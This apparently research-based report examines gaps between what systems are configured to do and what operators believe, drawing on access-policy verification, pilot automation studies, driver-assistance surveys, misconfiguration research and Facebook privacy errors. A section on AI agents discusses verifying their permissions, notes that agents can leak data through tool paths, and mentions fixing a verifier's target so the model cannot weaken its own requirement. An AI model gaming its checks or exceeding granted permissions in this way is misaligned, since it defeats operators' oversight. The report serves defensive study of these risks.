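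Modellers simplify, and a simplification can remove the fault they are looking for. A model of MCAS that included its modes but not its quantities would show that it could activate again, but not that the stabiliser could end up 5 degrees out of position. A model of Knight Capital's router built from the release plan would have shown the new code on all eight servers, and a model checker would have found no fault.

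### Proofs about access policies

Engineers have applied automated proof on a much larger scale to permissions in cloud computing, where customers rent storage and computing from a provider. A customer writes access policies, rules about who may do what to which files or machines. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates a policy into a logical formula. Zelkova passes the formula to a solver, a program that looks for either values that make the formula true or a proof that there are none.

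A small policy in Amazon Web Services' *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) shows the idea. One rule allows a particular account to read the files in a storage area. Another forbids any access to those files from outside a certain private network, and a prohibition overrides a permission. The policy therefore allows a request only if

account = the named one AND action = read AND file is in the storage area AND network = the private one

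An engineer adds the condition "network ≠ the private one" to find out whether anybody can read the files from outside the private network. No request can meet both conditions on the network, so the solver proves that nobody can. If someone deletes the prohibition, the contradiction disappears and the solver can find a request that gets through. An engineer testing the policy by hand could try only some of the possible networks. No known method solves every case of the general problem quickly.

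Such tools calculate the part of *configured authority* that lies in the policy. They do not calculate what anyone believes about it, but they could compare the two if someone wrote the belief down. *AutoCedar* (2026) treats a policy as the set of requests it permits. For policies in Cedar, a language from Amazon, a solver can determine whether one set contains another. If an administrator writes a second policy stating what she thinks the first one allows, any request that only the first permits is unrecognised authority, and any request that only the second permits is access she wrongly assumes people have.

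Amazon can check whether a policy grants public access without asking customers what they intended. Zelkova underlies a feature that blocks public access to stored files, according to *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that the definition of "public" must not require extra information from the customer, so that the feature works with one click. Amazon counts a policy as public if it grants access beyond a small set of trusted parties, such as named accounts.

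This check uses a sensible guess, that most people don't want their files to be public, in place of the customer's belief. As a result, a customer who publishes files deliberately fails the check despite having no gap between belief and configuration, and a customer who names the wrong account by mistake can pass despite having one.

*Effective authority* can also exceed what the policy permits. In Miller and Shapiro's example, a proof that Bob is not permitted to read the password file would be correct, but Alice could still send him copies.

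### Verifying the permissions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files and sending e-mail. It has no short list of states to compare with an operator's picture of it, because its next action can depend on everything it has read. Ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different inputs, and nobody can reliably group these into modes. Several papers from 2026 therefore prove properties of the permissions around the agent and leave open how it behaves within them.

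Cedar is an obvious candidate for writing those permissions, but it judges each request separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns an agent's written instructions into Cedar policies, acknowledges that this is a limitation for tasks in which the order of actions matters. In the share-trading example, a Cedar policy could cap each order but not the day's total, unless another component tracked that total. *Agenra* (2026) proposes an authorisation language that keeps track of state.

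*FAVA* (2026) addresses the problem of Alice and Bob. It represents an agent's data sources, tools and destinations as a graph and labels sensitive data. A rule might forbid anything labelled "secret" from reaching the network. The solver checks whole paths through the graph, so it can catch cases where an agent is allowed to read a file and send messages, but not to send that file's data. The guarantee covers only the graph, so if the software that built it from written descriptions missed a connection, data could still leak even though the proof was valid.

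Someone also has to decide what the permissions should be. *AutoCedar* has a language model write the policy and a verifier check it against a target. The target comes from reviewed material and is fixed before the model starts, so the model cannot make its task easier by changing the requirement. But if the reviewers misunderstood what they approved, the verifier will check the policy against a mistaken target.

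## Simulator experiments and surveys of pilots and drivers

Rushby chose his modelled pilot's beliefs himself. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods at Ohio State University studied what real pilots believe, both by questioning them and by putting them in situations where a wrong belief would lead to a wrong action. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a survey, a set of training observations and a simulator experiment, all on the Boeing 737-300.

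They studied the flight management system, the computers that help pilots plan a flight and can steer the aircraft along the planned path. Pilots can type a route with its altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit and let the system follow it, or they can dial a single target, such as a heading, into a separate panel and select a mode that reaches the target and holds it. The system also changes mode on its own, such as when the aircraft reaches an altitude or when the pilot's instruction would push the airspeed out of its safe range. Short labels on a flight display show which modes are active.

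### What pilots reported

A survey published in 1992 went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents had flown the 737-300 for 944 hours on average. About two-thirds agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they still did not understand.

Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so these shares are a poor guide to the whole airline. The incidents the pilots described are more useful. Many involved vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer plans and flies climbs and descents, and 38 reports concerned its logic and calculations alone.

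In one of these incidents, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, they had passed that point and the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The automatic start of the descent was an *assumed function*. The rapid descent that followed was *unrecognised authority*, if the crew did not know how fast the computer would take the aircraft down to regain the path.

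Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Typically, the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed drifted out of range, and the system switched to a mode that brings the airspeed back within limits. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

Fifty-four reports concerned data that the system refused to accept. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software at the time, and an entry in the right format for one aircraft could produce the message "Invalid Entry" in another. Some of these refusals contributed to aircraft straying from their assigned altitudes. Knight Capital's staff similarly took its eight servers to be one system when they were not all running the same code, but the pilots, unlike Knight's staff, found out immediately.

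Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the basics, and by the later sessions their mistakes mostly concerned how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot who could describe what the autothrottle did in a normal take-off might be unable to use that knowledge when they had to abandon a take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, and a questionnaire will not detect that the pilot is unable to apply it.

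### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

For their simulator experiment, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods designed a flight around the problems they had collected. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a fixed-base training simulator. Fourteen had flown passengers in the 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer recorded what each pilot did, and during quiet phases the pilots answered questions about what the system would do next.

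Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations and at predicting the system's behaviour.

| Question | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | Pull the thrust levers back and disconnect the autothrottle, which otherwise advances them again | 16 of 20 left out the autothrottle |
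| Which mode labels will appear during the take-off run? | One as the autothrottle sets take-off power, another once the pilot can override it | 15 of 20 did not name both |
| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | Below 2,000 feet | 15 of 20 did not know the height |
| How do you leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on? | Any of three methods | 7 of 20 knew none |
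| How does the system hold its speed when it descends along a computed path? | Through a particular combination of pitch and engine power | 11 of 20 did not know |

The take-off question reveals a potentially serious gap between the autothrottle's authority and pilots' understanding of it. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still moving the thrust levers towards take-off power. A pilot who pulls them back without disconnecting it expects the engines to stay at idle, but the autothrottle can increase power again while the aircraft is braking.

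The answers also show why it can be hard to say what is in a person's U. When the experimenters asked the 16 pilots directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three realised that they had forgotten it. These three knew how the autothrottle behaved but had not applied this knowledge to the situation, while the other 13 did not understand its behaviour. The three would have shown no gap on a written test, but they might have acted just like the others on a runway with no one to prompt them. Understanding measured during a task therefore deserves more weight than understanding measured in a classroom.

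The approach question revealed false beliefs as well as gaps in knowledge. Six pilots wrongly thought they could leave the approach mode by pressing its button a second time, and five wrongly thought that selecting another vertical mode would do it. If air traffic control ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, a pilot with one of these beliefs would lose time on an action that did nothing. In a similar but less urgent incident from the survey, the crew tried two other modes without success and finally turned all the automation off.

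The experimenters also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. A marker and the steering bars then disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. Fifty-four per cent correctly said what the aircraft would do next, and 15 per cent knew how a failure below 1,500 feet would differ. (These percentages fit a group of 13 pilots, not 20, so the test probably did not reach everyone.)

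With only 20 pilots, these shares are imprecise. If the pilots had been a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with about 58 to 92 per cent of pilots in general. They were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, it is very unlikely that only a handful of pilots at that airline had the gap in understanding of the autothrottle.

Sarter and Woods also deliberately chose situations that earlier pilots had found confusing, so the error rates measure how pilots cope with the most confusing parts of the system, not how much of it they misunderstand overall. The take-off question was hypothetical. A pilot with a hand on the thrust levers would probably feel them start to move, and might catch in practice a mistake he made in conversation.

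### Do pilots notice a change of mode?

Pilots need to know which mode is active as well as what each mode does. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested this awareness at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches by choosing an angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered a different mode, which controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft descended much too fast. Ten of the twelve pilots did not notice the high rate before the aircraft was significantly off its intended path.

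Because the experimenter caused the error, the pilots had no memory of a slip that might have made them suspicious. In an actual cockpit, pilots usually press the wrong button themselves and may or may not notice. The result is only about detection, but it is clear on that point because a descent that is far too steep shows up on several instruments besides the mode label.

In a later experiment, researchers tracked the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, during a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The scenario included several events designed to test the pilots' monitoring, and the researchers tested their understanding of the automation afterwards. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indications of what the automation was doing.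 They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode label but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft.

The last finding complicates any remedy that relies on pilots looking more often. It is also relevant to the Asiana 214 accident, in which nobody noted the word HOLD. Eye tracking could have shown whether one of the pilots had looked at the word, but not whether he had understood it.

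Pilots can sometimes tell which mode is active without looking at its label, however. Other eye-tracking work has found that crews keep track of the autopilot in a variety of ways and rely little on the labels. A pilot who sees the aircraft level off at the right altitude has good evidence about the mode. This works well until two modes that have been producing the same behaviour diverge, and by then the aircraft may already be doing something the pilot does not want. Woods and Sarter (1998) report in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews generally discover their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. For example, they notice that the aircraft has flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

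These experiments also leave out a normal safeguard in airliners, a second pilot who is supposed to catch what the first misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that researchers had mostly studied individual pilots in the flying role and rarely how a crew monitors together, so he tracked the eyes of 17 complete Boeing 737 crews. If two pilots each missed half of all mode changes independently, both would miss only a quarter of them. It is doubtful that their misses are independent, though, because two pilots trained by the same airline are likely to share the same false beliefs and to be distracted by the same events.

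Mode errors and surprises still occurred in an aircraft newer than those in the early experiments. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports a full-mission simulation on the Airbus A320, which was then among the most advanced automated airliners. There also seemed to be more cases in which pilots intervened late, or not at all, when the system did something they did not want. Sarter and Woods cautiously suggest that this may be because the A320's automation does more by itself and its functions are more closely connected. In the terms used here, a more capable system has a larger E, so the pilot's U has to grow with it to keep the gap the same size.

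### Two events a year

Airliners get into trouble less often than pilots' frequent failures in simulators might suggest. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* cites a survey by Joris Field of 145 airline pilots, who each experienced an average of two mode-confusion events a year. Vertical navigation was the most common source, and it had also been a major source on the 737-300.

The two kinds of result are easier to reconcile than they look. The number of events a pilot reports in a year is roughly

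flights × P(a revealing situation arises) × P(the belief is wrong) × P(the pilot notices and remembers)

where each probability assumes that the preceding condition is met. A simulator experiment makes the situation certain and measures the third factor. A survey measures the product of all four.

Suppose a pilot makes 300 flights a year, and one flight in 50 contains a situation in which a particular false belief would matter. If he holds that belief 80 per cent of the time, and notices and remembers the result 40 per cent of the time, he will report 300 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 events a year. Only the 80 per cent is based on a measurement, the share of pilots who forgot the autothrottle. The other numbers are invented, but the example shows that most pilots could get this wrong and still report being surprised only about twice a year.

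The survey also gives a rough lower bound on the number of mode errors on flights that end safely, which accident statistics do not include. But the survey may include some events that an investigator would not count, because each pilot decides what qualifies as mode confusion.

Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Simulations of complete flights produce many problems, ordinary operations produce occasional ones that mostly have no significant consequences, and a few contribute to accidents. They credit the pilots for much of this narrowing. Airlines and crews restrict the use of awkward functions, pass on warnings and develop recipes that work. On the 737-300, pilots would switch from the keyboard unit to the simpler panel when the situation became complicated or time was short. Such habits keep the aircraft safe on most days, but they do not close the gap in pilots' understanding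 of the automation.

A related survey, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, asked pilots about go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. Sixty per cent reported difficulties, most often with managing the vertical path or the automated flight systems, and half of those pilots had also had difficulties with go-arounds in the simulator. Go-arounds are rare and hurried, much like the situations that Sarter and Woods staged. But a pilot who knows exactly what the automation will do can still be too busy to stop the climb at the right altitude, so the 60 per cent must include many cases with no authority gap.

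An official American review in the 1990s also found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it behaved, according to the aviation journalist Learmount. Pilots disagreed widely about which modes suited which phases of flight and whether to switch the automation off in unusual situations. The review's agreement with Sarter and Woods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both contributed to the review.

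### Did experience narrow the gap?

Pilots' own reports suggest that experience reduced the gaps in their understanding. In the 1992 survey, 67 per cent of those with at least 1,200 hours on the 737-300 disagreed that it had modes and features they did not understand, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer hours. The difference was even larger for earlier experience with similar cockpits, with 11 per cent of pilots who had such experience reporting gaps, compared with 54 per cent of those who did not.

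The simulator results support this only in part. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the 14 experienced pilots and the six trainees on just three tasks:

- All six trainees had trouble using the programmed route to fly outward along a radio bearing, as did half of the experienced pilots.
- All six could not say what the system would do if they asked for too steep a climb, and neither could five of the 14 experienced pilots.
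- Five of the six could not describe how to programme a descent from cruising altitude to avoid traffic. Every experienced pilot could.

The trainees were also more likely than the experienced pilots to enter a new target and then forget to engage the mode that would use it, so the aircraft did not follow the instruction. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, while only two of the experienced pilots did, once each.

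Experience made no major difference to the take-off question or to leaving the approach mode. This is plausible, because a pilot changes altitude on every flight and sees what happens, but may go for years without abandoning a take-off at low speed. Ordinary flying therefore rarely corrects a false belief about it. Airlines still leave pilots to learn much about the automation this way. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a certain number of basic modes and that pilots learned the rest on passenger flights.

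Sarter and Woods suspect that experienced pilots are also overconfident, because the experiment revealed more and worse problems than the surveys had led them to expect. At least one participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison does not prove it, because the surveys covered the system in general, whereas the experiment tested its hardest parts, and the two groups of pilots were not the same. A better test would ask pilots to rate their understanding of a particular function and then put them in a situation that required that understanding.

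The experiment also had only six trainees. One pilot more or less changes their result by 17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of experience on the other tasks. However, in a separate experiment, pilots' performance on automation scenarios was related to how they thought the automation worked, but not to how much they had flown, how much automation they had used or where they had learned it. Flying hours are therefore a weak substitute for checking what a pilot believes about the automation.

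### Drivers and the names of their systems

Before the 737-300 pilots could fly passengers, they had to pass a four-hour simulator check that included eight tasks with the flight management system. Drivers who buy a car with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watch, don't have to pass a similar test. They may know little more about the system than its name and what the salesperson told them.

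In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published a survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, identifying each only by name. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system. For each of the other four names, the share was 33 per cent or less.

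One of the four was "Super Cruise", a General Motors system that allowed hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways, whereas Tesla told its drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The names therefore misled people in both directions, since many respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot and most thought it was unsafe with Super Cruise. The survey cannot fully separate the effect of the name "Autopilot" from that of the system's reputation, because some respondents must have heard of Tesla's system in the news.

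In an experiment that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published in 2020, two groups of drivers learned about the same system in the same kind of car, but under different invented names. One group's briefing called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed its abilities, while the other's called it "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do. The experiment shows that the way a company presents a system can change drivers' understanding of it while its configured authority stays the same. Because the name and the briefing changed together, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the name.

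In 2022 the IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which was self-driving. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. This time the figure was higher for Super Cruise than for Autopilot, so a name that sounds autonomous cannot be the whole explanation. Among owners, the car's behaviour on the road, the maker's advertising and the kind of buyer the car attracts probably matter more.

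A driver can also be comfortable with a system without misunderstanding it. One who believes the car will brake for anything in its path and one who knows that it sometimes fails but accepts the risk could give the same answer in the survey. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what the car will do in a specific situation, such as when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary lorry, much as Sarter and Woods asked pilots what the autothrottle would do at 40 knots.

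## Field studies of software settings, releases and permissions

The public learned of Knight Capital's unused trading code because of the losses it caused. To find out how common such problems are in systems that have not failed, researchers have collected the settings of thousands of customers, fed wrong values to programs, and interviewed the people who control access to files and doors. Most of this work measures E and provides little information about U.

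Field studies show that routine work can create a gap between a system's configured authority and operators' understanding of it, even when no one makes a major mistake. This can happen when a technician installs a release, a developer adds an option or an administrator gives a colleague access to a folder.

### Releases that miss a machine

A firm that runs one program on many servers usually installs a new version on them in turn. If a technician skips a server, as one did at Knight, or the installation fails there without an obvious error, the staff wrongly believe that every server follows the same rules.

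The risk grows quickly with the number of machines. If each installation has a probability p of failing unnoticed, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure among N servers is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each server independently had a 1 per cent chance of missing a release, an invented figure, the chance that at least one would miss it is about 8 per cent for eight servers, the number Knight had, and over 99 per cent for 500. Real failures are not independent, because one faulty script can miss fifty machines at once. Releases that reach every server are therefore more common than this calculation suggests, but those that fail miss more servers.

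*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (2011) reports that between 21.7 and 57.3 per cent of misconfigurations, depending on the system, involved settings outside the system under examination, some of them on different machines. Few of these were necessarily partial releases, but an administrator could check every setting of a program, find them all correct, and still be wrong about what the program would do.

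### Options that outlive their purpose

Developers often put new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the code on or off. This lets them install the code before they want it to run and turn it off quickly if it causes problems. Once the new code works reliably, the flag and the old code are no longer needed, but deleting them takes time and might break something. If nobody deletes the old code, it becomes a *dormant function*, as Power Peg did.

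Ordinary settings accumulate in the same way. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) counted the settings in successive manuals for a commercial storage product they call Storage-A and for three open-source systems: the Apache web server, the MySQL database and Hadoop, which processes large amounts of data. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

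| Software | Settings added per release | Settings removed per release | Settings in total | Releases needed to remove them all at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage-A | 13.65 | 1.87 | 412 | 220 |
| Apache | 5.19 | 0.61 | 587 | 960 |
| MySQL | 2.54 | 0.53 | 461 | 870 |
| Hadoop | 4.14 | 0.39 | 312 | 800 |

Developers intend many feature flags to be temporary, so flags should disappear faster than this, and the table is only a rough guide to how long they last. But the likely reasons for slow removal apply to flags too. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers want old installations to keep working and lack the knowledge or confidence to remove something a colleague introduced.

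Adding a setting is much easier. In one Hadoop discussion, a developer who was unsure which value was best proposed "making it configurable". The researchers later searched the mailing lists and the web and asked 15 Hadoop users, but found nobody who had ever changed the setting.

Such settings are common. The researchers had the configurations of all the many thousands of Storage-A customers on one version of the software. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers had changed the default for 54.1 per cent of the settings, and no customer had changed it for 23.3 per cent. Only 6.1 per cent of the settings had been changed by more than half of the customers. Configuration files that Apache and MySQL users had posted online showed a similar pattern, although these may not be typical because people tend to post their files when they are having trouble.

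An option that almost nobody uses may well be harmless, and a few customers may badly need it. It becomes *unrecognised authority* if something can activate it without the operator knowing, as Knight's reused flag did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether software with fewer settings has fewer errors.

### Defaults nobody chose

Developers choose a program's default settings without knowing the people who will use it. Because the program runs on the first try, the administrator has no reason to check the defaults, and they stay in place as the system takes on more important work.

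The same study covered 620 configuration problems that users had reported. Where a wrong setting had caused the problem and the settings were available, the user had wrongly kept a default in 17.5 per cent of the Apache cases, 30 per cent for Hadoop, 45.4 per cent for Storage-A and 53.3 per cent for MySQL. One Hadoop user twice lost a large amount of data on a dozen machines. The user had assumed that the storage was permanent, but the default location for the data was a temporary folder that did not survive a restart.

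Very few of these defaults belonged to settings that hardly anyone changes. Hiding such settings, as Xu and colleagues recommend, would therefore have directly prevented few of these errors, though administrators with less to read might have looked more carefully at the rest.

Ready-made configurations also act as defaults for access. People publish packaged software on the website Docker Hub for others to download and run, often with its access rules already written. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) reports that a tool called ACtests, applied to 193 public configurations from the site, found 168 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 72 packages. Maintainers had confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 44 when the paper appeared. The rest may include some they had not yet looked at and some they considered intentional.

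ACtests compares the access rules before and after a change and lists the requests that would be newly allowed or newly refused. An administrator can read the list and pick out the differences she didn't intend, which would otherwise become gaps between what the system allows and what she thinks it allows.

### Settings that a program rewrites or ignores

Administrators usually check a system's configuration file to learn what the system will do, but the program may not behave as the file specifies. In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) describe a tool that reads a program's source code and works out the rules for each setting, such as a requirement that a value lie between 4 and 255. The tool then deliberately breaks each rule and records whether the program identifies the mistake. The researchers used it to test Storage-A and six open-source server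 programs.

The programs reacted badly in 743 cases. In 26 they crashed or froze, in 35 they shut down without identifying the bad setting, and in 83 some function failed without a clear explanation. In 378 cases the program silently changed the value, and in 221 it silently ignored the setting. In four in five of the bad reactions, therefore, the program kept running with settings that did not match its configuration file.

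When the tool set an OpenLDAP parameter to 300, the directory server used 255 instead, though the file still read 300. The web proxy Squid treated "yes" and "enable" as "off" because it recognised only "on". Storage-A ignored the "MB" in "512MB" and used 512 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much. An administrator who relied on such a number as a limit would have a large authority gap, and the configuration file would seem to confirm her understanding.

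The researchers introduced these mistakes deliberately, so "four in five" describes how programs react to errors, not how often people make them. They also sampled 392 past cases of real mistakes from four of the systems. In 18 to 38 per cent of these, depending on the system, the setting met all the program's rules but did not do what the user intended. A checker cannot catch such a mistake from the program alone, because it would also need to know what the user wanted.

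Xu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, whose replies differed on who was responsible for a gap. Squid's developers fixed the problems immediately. OpenLDAP crashes if an administrator configures more than 16 listener threads, a limit the manual does not mention. A developer refused to change either the code or the manual because a larger number is not a valid setting. Another developer wrote that the few users who adjust such values "read the code".

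The developers have a point only when the manual states a rule clearly, although MySQL's manual ran to 4,502 pages. The tool found 85 rules that no manual, error message or setting name revealed. Under 47 of them, all in the file-transfer server VSFTP, one setting worked only if another had a particular value, so even a diligent reader of the manual would have expected the setting to work.

These tests are more than a decade old, and the developers have since fixed many of the faults, so the older percentages may not hold for current software. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, studied 823 more recent problems because they saw a continuing mismatch between published research and the misconfigurations that occur in practice.

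### Permissions through groups and shared accounts

Large organisations usually put people into groups or assign them roles, and give permissions to the group or role rather than giving each person access to each file separately. A group with m members and access to r folders represents m × r individual permissions. Adding a member creates r more, and adding a folder creates m more.

Suppose a group of 30 people has access to 40 folders, and an administrator adds a contractor who needs one of the folders. The contractor can now open all 40. A month later, a colleague gives the group access to the payroll folder because two members need it. The contractor can now read the payroll too, although nobody has changed her account. The administrator's understanding of her access was incomplete from the start, and the colleague's change made it less complete without either of them noticing.

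A web application typically connects to its database through a single account for all its users. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, point out that when the database refuses a request, it is usually refusing the application's account, not the complaining user's. An administrator who extends that account's permissions to help one user may extend what the application can do for every user.

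### Access granted to end a complaint

Refused requests are an important source of excess permissions. When a legitimate user cannot open a file and asks for help, the administrator sees an uninformative message, tries several changes and stops once the user can work again. If the changes let her, or everyone else, open too much, she has no reason to report it.

Shen and colleagues describe a real case in which a VSFTP server refused to deliver a file and reported only "Permission denied". The administrator opened the file to everyone, changed its owner and then removed the list that restricted who could log in. None of these changes helped, because a different setting blocked files with certain names. Unless the administrator reversed them, the first and third changes left the server more open than before.

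*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined cases from online forums and mailing lists. Administrators resolved 38.1 per cent of these access-denied problems by granting too much access, according to Shen and colleagues' summary. Many of the insecure changes came from trial and error, which the 2017 paper attributes largely to poor feedback from the software. People who ask for help online probably have harder problems or less experience than average, so the share for all administrators may be lower.

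Operators get poor feedback when a program refuses access. Shen and colleagues studied five widely used server programs and found that, by default, they recorded nothing at between 14.1 and 64.7 per cent of the places in the code where they could refuse access. The messages that did exist often omitted who was refused, what they tried to do or which object they tried to reach.

Two experiments suggest that better information would prevent most of these mistakes. Shen and colleagues gave 32 administrators six real cases. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with improved messages. *Multiview* describes a tool that works out several possible fixes and the access each would grant. In a similar test with 20 participants and five cases, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44 to 2 per cent. In both experiments the researchers were testing their own tool,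 and participants did not have colleagues pressing them for a quick fix, but the differences are too large to be explained by these limitations.

Someone who makes an insecure fix may understand exactly what it does. For example, she may open a folder to the whole company to get through a busy afternoon, intending to reverse the change on Monday. If she forgets, the folder stays open, and first her colleagues and eventually she herself will be wrong about who has access. By contrast, an administrator who has tried four changes in a row may not know which of them worked or what the others did.

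### What access managers know about their own rules

For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to files, rooms or both at two universities and three non-profit organisations. They distinguish policy makers, who decide who should have access, from implementers, who enter those decisions into the system. Policy makers often cannot view the rules in force. Implementers can view them but may not know what the rules should be or whether an employee has left or changed jobs.

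Knowing the current rules was the biggest challenge for many of the interviewees. Eleven of the 13 had at least one colleague who could change the same rules. They coped in different ways:

- David, who ran swipe cards and keys for one organisation, trusted his colleagues to handle normal requests but wanted notice of every change, because people asked him to explain any incident.
- Henry, who ran a university's card system, insisted that only one group could control each door.
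- Ralf, a network administrator, asked his colleagues to report all changes to him, and said that his memory was the organisation's most complete documentation.
- Fred, whose department had about ten people in his role, had given up trying to know the current state. He checked only that a new request did not conflict with the university's general policy.

All four names are pseudonyms. Ralf's U was probably the closest to E of anyone in the study, and his employer would have lost it if he had resigned. His manager had asked him to write it down, but a written copy would have been accurate only until the next unrecorded change. Fred's approach may have been sensible, though it sounds careless. With so many people making changes, he could judge each request on its merits but could not have kept an accurate picture of the whole.

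Bauer and colleagues describe the harm that old permissions can do. In 2008 the bank Société Générale reported a loss of $7.2 billion after an employee made trades far beyond the bank's limits. He had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and had kept access rights from his earlier job. Bauer and colleagues also cite a study of 49 insider attacks, in which 59 per cent of the attackers were former employees and 43 per cent still had authorised access at the time of the attack. The study covered only attacks, so it does not show what proportion of former employees keep their access.

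The study cannot show how common these problems are, because the researchers interviewed only thirteen people, whom they found through their own contacts. None worked for a commercial company. The interviews are valuable because they record what administrators thought they knew, which a scan of permissions cannot do. The researchers did not check those accounts against the systems, so the accuracy of Ralf's memory is unknown.

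### Counting excess permissions

Researchers can count excess permissions without interviewing anyone. If G is the set of permissions that a person or program holds and N is the set its task needs, the excess is G minus N, which should be empty under the principle of *least privilege*. Since N is seldom written down, researchers commonly substitute the set of permissions recorded as used over some period. This overstates the excess, because some needed permissions are rarely used. An accountant who uses a permission once a year, to close the books, has a 75 per cent chance of not using it during any given 90 days. If an administrator removed it for that reason, she would be unable to close the books.

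The count of excess permissions also doesn't directly measure what people believe about the permissions they have granted. Suppose two people each connect an AI agent to a mailbox to sort their messages, and the connection lets the agent read, move, send and delete them. Sorting requires only the first two, so each agent has two excess permissions. One owner read the permissions before agreeing and accepted the risk. The other thinks the agent can only sort. Both have broken the rule of least privilege to the same degree, but only the second has an authority gap.

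Records of use are also weaker evidence of what an agent might do than of what an ordinary program might do. If a mail-sorting program has not sent a message in a month, its code may contain no instruction to send one. If an agent has not sent one, this shows mainly that no message it has read so far has led it to. An agent that works through its owner's account has the permissions of every group the owner belongs to, including any the owner has forgotten.

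Questions that people ask in public come closer to showing what they believe. Researchers writing for the Internet Society analysed more than 251,000 posts about security and privacy from 2008 to 2024 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They traced people's difficulties in configuring cloud services to technical errors, poor usability and insufficient support. But like pilots' incident reports, such posts leave out mistakes that people have not noticed.

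### Intended and actual sharing on Facebook

A few studies have compared what people want a system to do with what they have set it up to do. *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for physical security in an office. *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network* (Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin) made it for Facebook, and comes closest to measuring the gap this report describes. Facebook users count as operators here because they control the settings that determine who is automatically shown their posts.

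In late 2010, 65 students at Columbia University answered questions about privacy, and 95 per cent said that their Facebook settings reflected their attitude to privacy. They then filled in a grid with 12 kinds of information, such as family, alcohol and religion, and four audiences: friends, friends of friends, members of the same network, and everyone. They marked each of the 48 cells "show", "hide" or "apathetic".

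Next, the researchers' program sorted each student's posts into the 12 kinds by keyword. It checked what each audience could see by using test profiles, including a friend of the student and a stranger. Where the result differed from the student's choice, the program showed the student the post, and the researchers counted the mismatch only if the student confirmed that it was a mistake.

| | Visible, but the student wanted it hidden | Hidden, but the student wanted it visible |
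|---|---|---|
| Nearest equivalent | E minus U: unrecognised authority | U minus E: an assumed function |
| Students with at least one | 94 per cent | 85 per cent |
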